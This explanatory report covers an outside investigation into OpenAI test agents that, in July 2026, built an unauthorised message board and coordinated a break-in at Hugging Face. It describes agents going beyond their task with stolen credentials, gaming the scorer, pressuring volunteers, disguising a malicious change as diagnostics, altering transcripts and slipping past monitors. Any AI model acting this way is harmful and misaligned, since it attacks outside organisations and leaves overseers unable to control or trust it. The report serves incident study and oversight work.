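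While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

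No single agent was in charge, however. Stopping PHASEONE[big] would have left about 90% of the assignments in place, and other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The eleven most important of these coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, when many runs ended together for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept using the board, and a new coordinator emerged the next day. To end this kind of cooperation, an overseer probably has to close the channel as well as stop the leading agents.

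The agents developed a few commands to avoid interfering with one another. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to give permission to proceed. A shared file or project could also have an owner.

In one case, agent B owned a modified program that a team had placed in Artifactory's cache. The program disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy, but hesitated because only B had permission to write to the cache. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

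Other agents followed the rules in form only. One made a risky proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. OpenAI quotes a complaint about another agent whose programs were blocking a queue and which had ignored requests to pause. The order to HOLD during the attack worked better. After the coordinator JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to wait, other agents reasoned that they should respect the request.

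Wijk and colleagues relied on AI models to find and summarise most of their examples, and they warn that the models may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents' activities were.

### What the group could learn that one agent could not

An agent stops running soon after it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. An agent called 49903 realised that an agent could get around this by leaving behind a small program before submitting. The program would detect the scorer and post a report to the board. The agent that took the risk would gain nothing from the report, but the other agents could read it.

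In the first attempts, agents set off their own programs, raising false alarms for which they had to apologise. A few then reported that something had read the flag. PHASEONE[big] later revived the idea, appointed agents to lead the work and had them recruit volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. Early on 11 July, a volunteer called URI23816B submitted its answer after several other agents had helped with its program. The resulting report contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The project took two days and many agents, and no agent could have done it alone because each gets only one final submission.

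Sharing information also spread errors. Some agents noticed that their virtual machines occasionally restarted, and hoped to use this to load easier target programs. They first blamed a memory shortage, but dropped that theory when others reported restarts without one. One agent announced on slim evidence that the restarts followed a regular schedule, and others soon disproved its prediction. Later, another agent persuaded several others to speed up their plans by predicting a wave of restarts, which did not come at the predicted time. Agents eventually automated their record of restarts, which gave them better information than guessing had.

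### How agents came to risk their own tasks

Much of this research required an agent to risk failing its task. In one type of experiment, an agent deliberately disabled its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, the agent could no longer complete its task. Other experiments damaged the system that ran the agents' commands, and some runs stopped altogether.

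The recruiters' main argument was that the volunteer had little to lose. They looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had seen their flag and believed they could no longer pass. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing and that an experiment would reduce this to zero. If the result raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each, the group gains one expected pass and loses 0.02. These numbers are invented, but several agents reasoned roughly this way. One had plenty of budget left and worried about giving it up. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

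The argument depended on the false belief about the scorer. An agent that had seen its flag could have submitted it and passed, so the volunteers that thought they had nothing to lose were giving up full marks.

Recruiters also pressured agents. One told a hesitant agent that the agent had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds of others, then asked it to "please honor commit". The agent had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to keep its promise, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Another coordinator was more careful and gave permission only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

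The agents gave some weight to their own interests. Agent 49903, which had first suggested leaving a program to observe the scorer, prepared one for its own submission. It then decided the risk to its task was too high and deleted the program minutes before submitting. After agent 53927 tried to force a restart and never reported back, others warned against repeating the experiment.

Still, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking the group's help while avoiding shared work. Most agents shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't benefit their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. They may have been generous because they were trained to collaborate. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model, and copies of a model may tend to treat one another's goals as their own. The records don't show which explanation is right.

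### Why most joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining on 11 July. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
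| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expected the attack to help with their shared problem, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. So agents seem to have joined the attack mainly because the board gave them a chance to pursue a goal they already had. The labels are rough because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them in detail.

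The agents often knew that they were going beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could lead one another into unintended behaviour because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

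A few agents held back. At least one refused to take part after identifying another agent's actions as malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because it thought that would be unethical.

In a third case, an agent had obtained access to somebody's email account and asked the board for consent to write to a researcher and request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. The veto apparently came from 38148c, which had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and built the first attack on the company's servers.

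In that case, agents also treated the board as an authority. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the misconduct outside the board, to a person or otherwise, and none in which an agent did so. Some agents thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, while others raised their concerns on the board. A channel for reporting to people might have helped the few agents with doubts, but the agents that wanted the attack to continue would have had no reason to use it.

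### Reading the board

The first request for help shows how much of a message a reader can understand from its words alone:

| Part of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zz | Puts the message at the top of the list |
| HELP | A request for help |
| PHASEONE | The program that the agent had to attack |
| ARV010841 | The flaw that it had to use |
| NO_CONSUMER | No other part of the program uses the data that the flaw affects |
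| SEEK_IDEA | Asks for suggestions |

In plain English, the message means: "I need help with flaw ARV010841 in the PhaseOne program. Nothing in the program uses the data that the flaw affects. Does anyone have an idea?" Anyone can understand the words "help" and "seek idea", but the middle of the message makes sense only to someone who knows the task.

Other agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks, which gave them a shared background that an outside reader lacked. The messages worked like a private code, though the agents probably weren't trying to hide anything from people. They had to fit their messages into folder names, and they left out what their readers already knew.

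Wijk and colleagues had the records but still struggled to understand some of the agents' language. They at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and reasoning meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was usually the name of an agent. They also could not work out what one agent meant when it asked another to "bind forge".

Simple text patterns sorted about 93% of the board's entries into categories. Most of these were pieces of files, which made up about 87% of all entries and are easy to recognise by their format. The patterns also sorted about 70,700 messages. More than half of these shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, about 10% reported results, and the rest were automated logs and attempts to coordinate. Another 81,751 entries remained unsorted, most of them probably more pieces of files. It is also hard to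 tell what a message contains from its category, since agents might share an idea for solving a task honestly or for breaking into a company.

Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them (77%), meaning that they could put the pieces together and recover the content. Most of the files were compressed archives, many of which had arrived damaged or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues examined or ran far fewer files than they decoded, so the 77% is the share that could be opened, whether or not anyone has understood them.

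Nobody had permitted this cooperation, although OpenAI had provided the server and the agents may have taken one another's assignments for legitimate instructions. The cooperation was intelligible in outline. From the transcripts, investigators could establish the agents' main projects, why the agents pursued them and how these projects led to the attack. They could often read the agents' purposes directly, because the agents reasoned openly about cheating. But they could not follow every exchange, and they depended on AI models to get through the material. The board was much harder to follow than the truce that Anthropic's agents reached in commit messages, but far easier to follow than a code passed between agents as internal states.

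An outline of the conversation may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to stop the agents. On 9 July, one agent posted "MODAL_FUNCTION_RCE_DISCOVERED". RCE stands for remote code execution (running one's own commands on someone else's computer), and Modal is a cloud company that had nothing to do with the test. A security engineer could have told from that message alone that something was wrong.

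### Improvised boards elsewhere

Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been creating unauthorised boards of several kinds since at least May. The German-language wiki that Murtuza studied may be another example, since the agents there called themselves OpenAI models. A board can also be useful to agents that never ran at the same time. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the Artifactory board and adopted the use of signatures. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

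Other companies' models have also improvised such boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, who point to a case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skill. The institute had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count actions against outsiders, so they do not show how often agents communicated. But in the case Anderson describes, the copies of Mythos 5 that coordinated through public code repositories had no access to OpenAI's Artifactory server, so fixing that server would not have stopped them.

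## The July 2026 message board at OpenAI: what was noticed and how it was reconstructed

OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives dates for what its staff and security tools noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
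| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan for open ports, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that agents had administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory accounts | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
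| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

### What staff missed and what they misjudged

For most of July, OpenAI did not notice what the agents were doing. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations, and it reports no alert between 7 July, when testing resumed, and 19 July. In that time the agents built a new message board, broke into Hugging Face and lost their access again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

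People had seen the board in May and June but did not treat it as urgent. Responders on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to move through the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so a port scan may have looked like a normal part of the test. Agents had made themselves administrators of the server on 26 June, and they kept that access until the server failed.

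The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or why it mattered, when they dealt with the failure eight days later. Responders addressed the break-in by removing the shared credential from new runs, blocking the route to administrator access and limiting the requests that agents could send. But agents could still create folders on the rebuilt server, which was all they needed to start another board. The agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on 8 July.

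The automated alerts concerned a port scan, a failed server and odd account requests. These were all side effects of the agents' activity, and no alert concerned a message. Agents that sent as many messages but put less strain on the network might not have set off any alerts.

Even on 19 July, the agents had more than five hours to act between the alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine Artifactory ran on and created a new administrator account.

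OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. When agents cooperate through outside services, a company may need other organisations' logs to establish what its own agents did.

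Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, the timeline comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess its safeguards or its handling of the incident. Their report therefore includes no check of OpenAI's account of why staff let the June run continue.

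### Six days with the records

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. The company invited them back twice in August after they reported gaps in the data. Over six days on site, they interviewed nine researchers and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

Their record of the messages was a copy of the part of Artifactory's cache that contained the main board. It had about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' prefix for messages. They sampled the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. But over 90% of it seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking tests, and less than 5% looked like the ordinary traffic the server was there to handle. Measuring the share of ordinary traffic would have given someone good reason to investigate,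 even without reading any messages.

Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' chains of thought. These gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, they looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example after running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, the estimate for step 60, a third of the way between them, would be 10:10.

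To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The test is easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster. An organisation that stores a time with every action doesn't need to estimate them.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, so they picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts contain only a third of the activity, a thorough search should find that action for only about a third of the messages.

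This test revealed a serious gap in the early set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages, 15 of them about the attack on Hugging Face. They traced only three of the 15 to their authors, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the early set contained about 30% of the activity.

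For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the board's location followed by "zz". This gave 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent, and found no author for the last one.

Most of the six had no matching action either because the transcript ended too early or because the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had reset and erased part of the record. After a reset, one agent mentioned in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages under its own name.

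Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a record of a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 messages supports these figures only roughly. The team identified the agent behind each of 99 messages, so the true share could be from about 95% to nearly 100%. They traced 93 messages to an exact action, so that share could be from about 86% to 97%.

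Searching the transcripts for signs of wrongdoing missed most of the attack, while searching for agents that had used the same shared folder found nearly all the agents involved. The early set of transcripts may have been small for other reasons too. Still, anyone investigating a group of agents should probably look first at what the agents shared, and then at which of them did something wrong.

Tracing starts from messages on a known board, so it can't reveal a channel that nobody knows about. OpenAI estimates that this part of the cache contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but Wijk and colleagues did not check that figure carefully. Agents also passed data to one another outside Artifactory, including through datasets on Hugging Face, though apparently much less of it.

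Deleted messages would be missing from the sample as well. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents regained administrator access, and that access would have made deletion easier.

The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. The alterations Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report resolves the difference. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

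### AI analysts and their mistakes

Nobody could read that many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, the model's safety filters interfered with the work because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI had to provide a version without the filters.

Much of the analysis was done in sweeps, in which the model went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a person. It listed the most relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries along with a random selection and wrote a summary. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set and checked selected passages themselves.

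The sweeps missed things they were designed to find, so several overlapping searches are safer than one, even when they seem redundant. A sweep for communication outside the main board missed agents that were leaving messages in the property fields of cached files. A different sweep, for attempts to delete or change messages, found those messages. An early sweep for deception missed the altered transcripts. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a person produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

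The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could absorb. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from two sweeps, on large joint projects and on team structures. Both topics bear directly on how the agents cooperated, so the published account of their cooperation is probably incomplete.

Some of the analysts' errors were simple. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

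The AI analysts' charitable readings were harder to catch. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

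About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on this same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of deliberate lying in the analysis but are not confident they would have detected it. Having a model from another company reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check. Readers on an online forum asked whether OpenAI had allowed this.

Wijk and colleagues think that people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Even with AI, it cost about $300 per transcript. At that rate, investigating the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week would cost about $30 million a week, although most of those transcripts are probably much shorter. A company can afford such a reconstruction after a serious incident, but not as routine monitoring.

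### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have caught

OpenAI objected to agents with independent tasks collaborating outside its official tool, not to communication between agents in itself. This position is reasonable, but it makes monitoring harder. OpenAI has to tell permitted messages from forbidden ones, whereas a company that banned all contact between agents could treat any message as a violation.

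OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident. It says its filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, giving agents the scaffolding and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of its level under the plainer instructions used to test research models. OpenAI also tried auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

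These safeguards did not protect anyone in July because OpenAI tests hacking skill without them, to measure what a model can do. The results also concern hacking more than cooperation. Agents posted to the board with the ordinary permissions they used to install software, so a check on actions that need elevated permissions might have missed every message. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but their investigation did not cover this question.

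OpenAI also says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, the security team would have received an urgent alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began at about 04:40 on 11 July, so the alert could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then the main board was nearly 30 hours old, and agents had already taken over another company's customer workspace. The incident is also an easy test for the monitor, because OpenAI had been studying it for five weeks, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers know well than on a new one.

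### OpenAI's plan for monitoring and response

As OpenAI extends its chain-of-thought monitoring beyond internal coding, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up something concerning.

OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, responders confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. OpenAI is also developing tools to stop every run of a given test at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

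Staff still have to follow the rule, and in September they took more than two hours to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

Two parts of the plan address cooperation specifically. OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It is also expanding its training to make agents harder to manipulate through unverified channels. The escalation rule might have helped in May or June, when people had seen the board. OpenAI says that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why nobody took charge of it.

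Such a rule helps only once someone has noticed the coordination. The problems OpenAI says its monitors look for include deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. Communication between agents is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, so the monitors may cover it anyway. They examine "sequences of activity", though OpenAI does not specify whether a sequence can include several agents' runs. The plan also doesn't mention linking the transcripts of agents that use the same files, which is how OpenAI eventually found nearly all the participants.

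OpenAI's changes to its infrastructure may do more than its monitors to prevent another message board. It has removed Artifactory from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that high-risk runs can reach. It is also adding separate layers of network controls, so an agent that breaks through one layer still faces another. These changes should close many channels, including some that nobody has discovered. But agents whose work still requires a shared service may find a way to leave messages in it.

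### The terms of outside access

METR had already described the access that a full investigation of a serious incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues received only part of that access:

| Access that METR wants | What the investigators had |
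|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | A nearly complete set for one week, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rerun one of its agents with a changed message to see whether the agent would still join the attack. Their evidence about why most agents joined comes from the agents' written reasoning.

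The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded the events of 19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July, so they could say little about the older board.

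OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions that they could not describe, and they say it had not, except where noted. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. They acknowledge that they made some decisions partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

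An earlier review had stricter terms. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous purposes. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. In 2026, OpenAI could still remove facts, but the investigators could tell readers if a removal mattered.

Critics on an online forum argued that the new terms still did not make the investigators independent. OpenAI chose the scope, supplied the data and the AI analysts, could cut the text, and could decline to invite the investigators back. One critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air accidents. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data when the first sets proved inadequate.

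The narrow scope seems a bigger problem than the redactions. The investigators could warn readers about an important cut, but they had no mandate to find out why people who had seen the board did not stop the agents. State authorities may learn more, since they do not need the company's invitation to investigate. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI calling for more details of the incident. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena.
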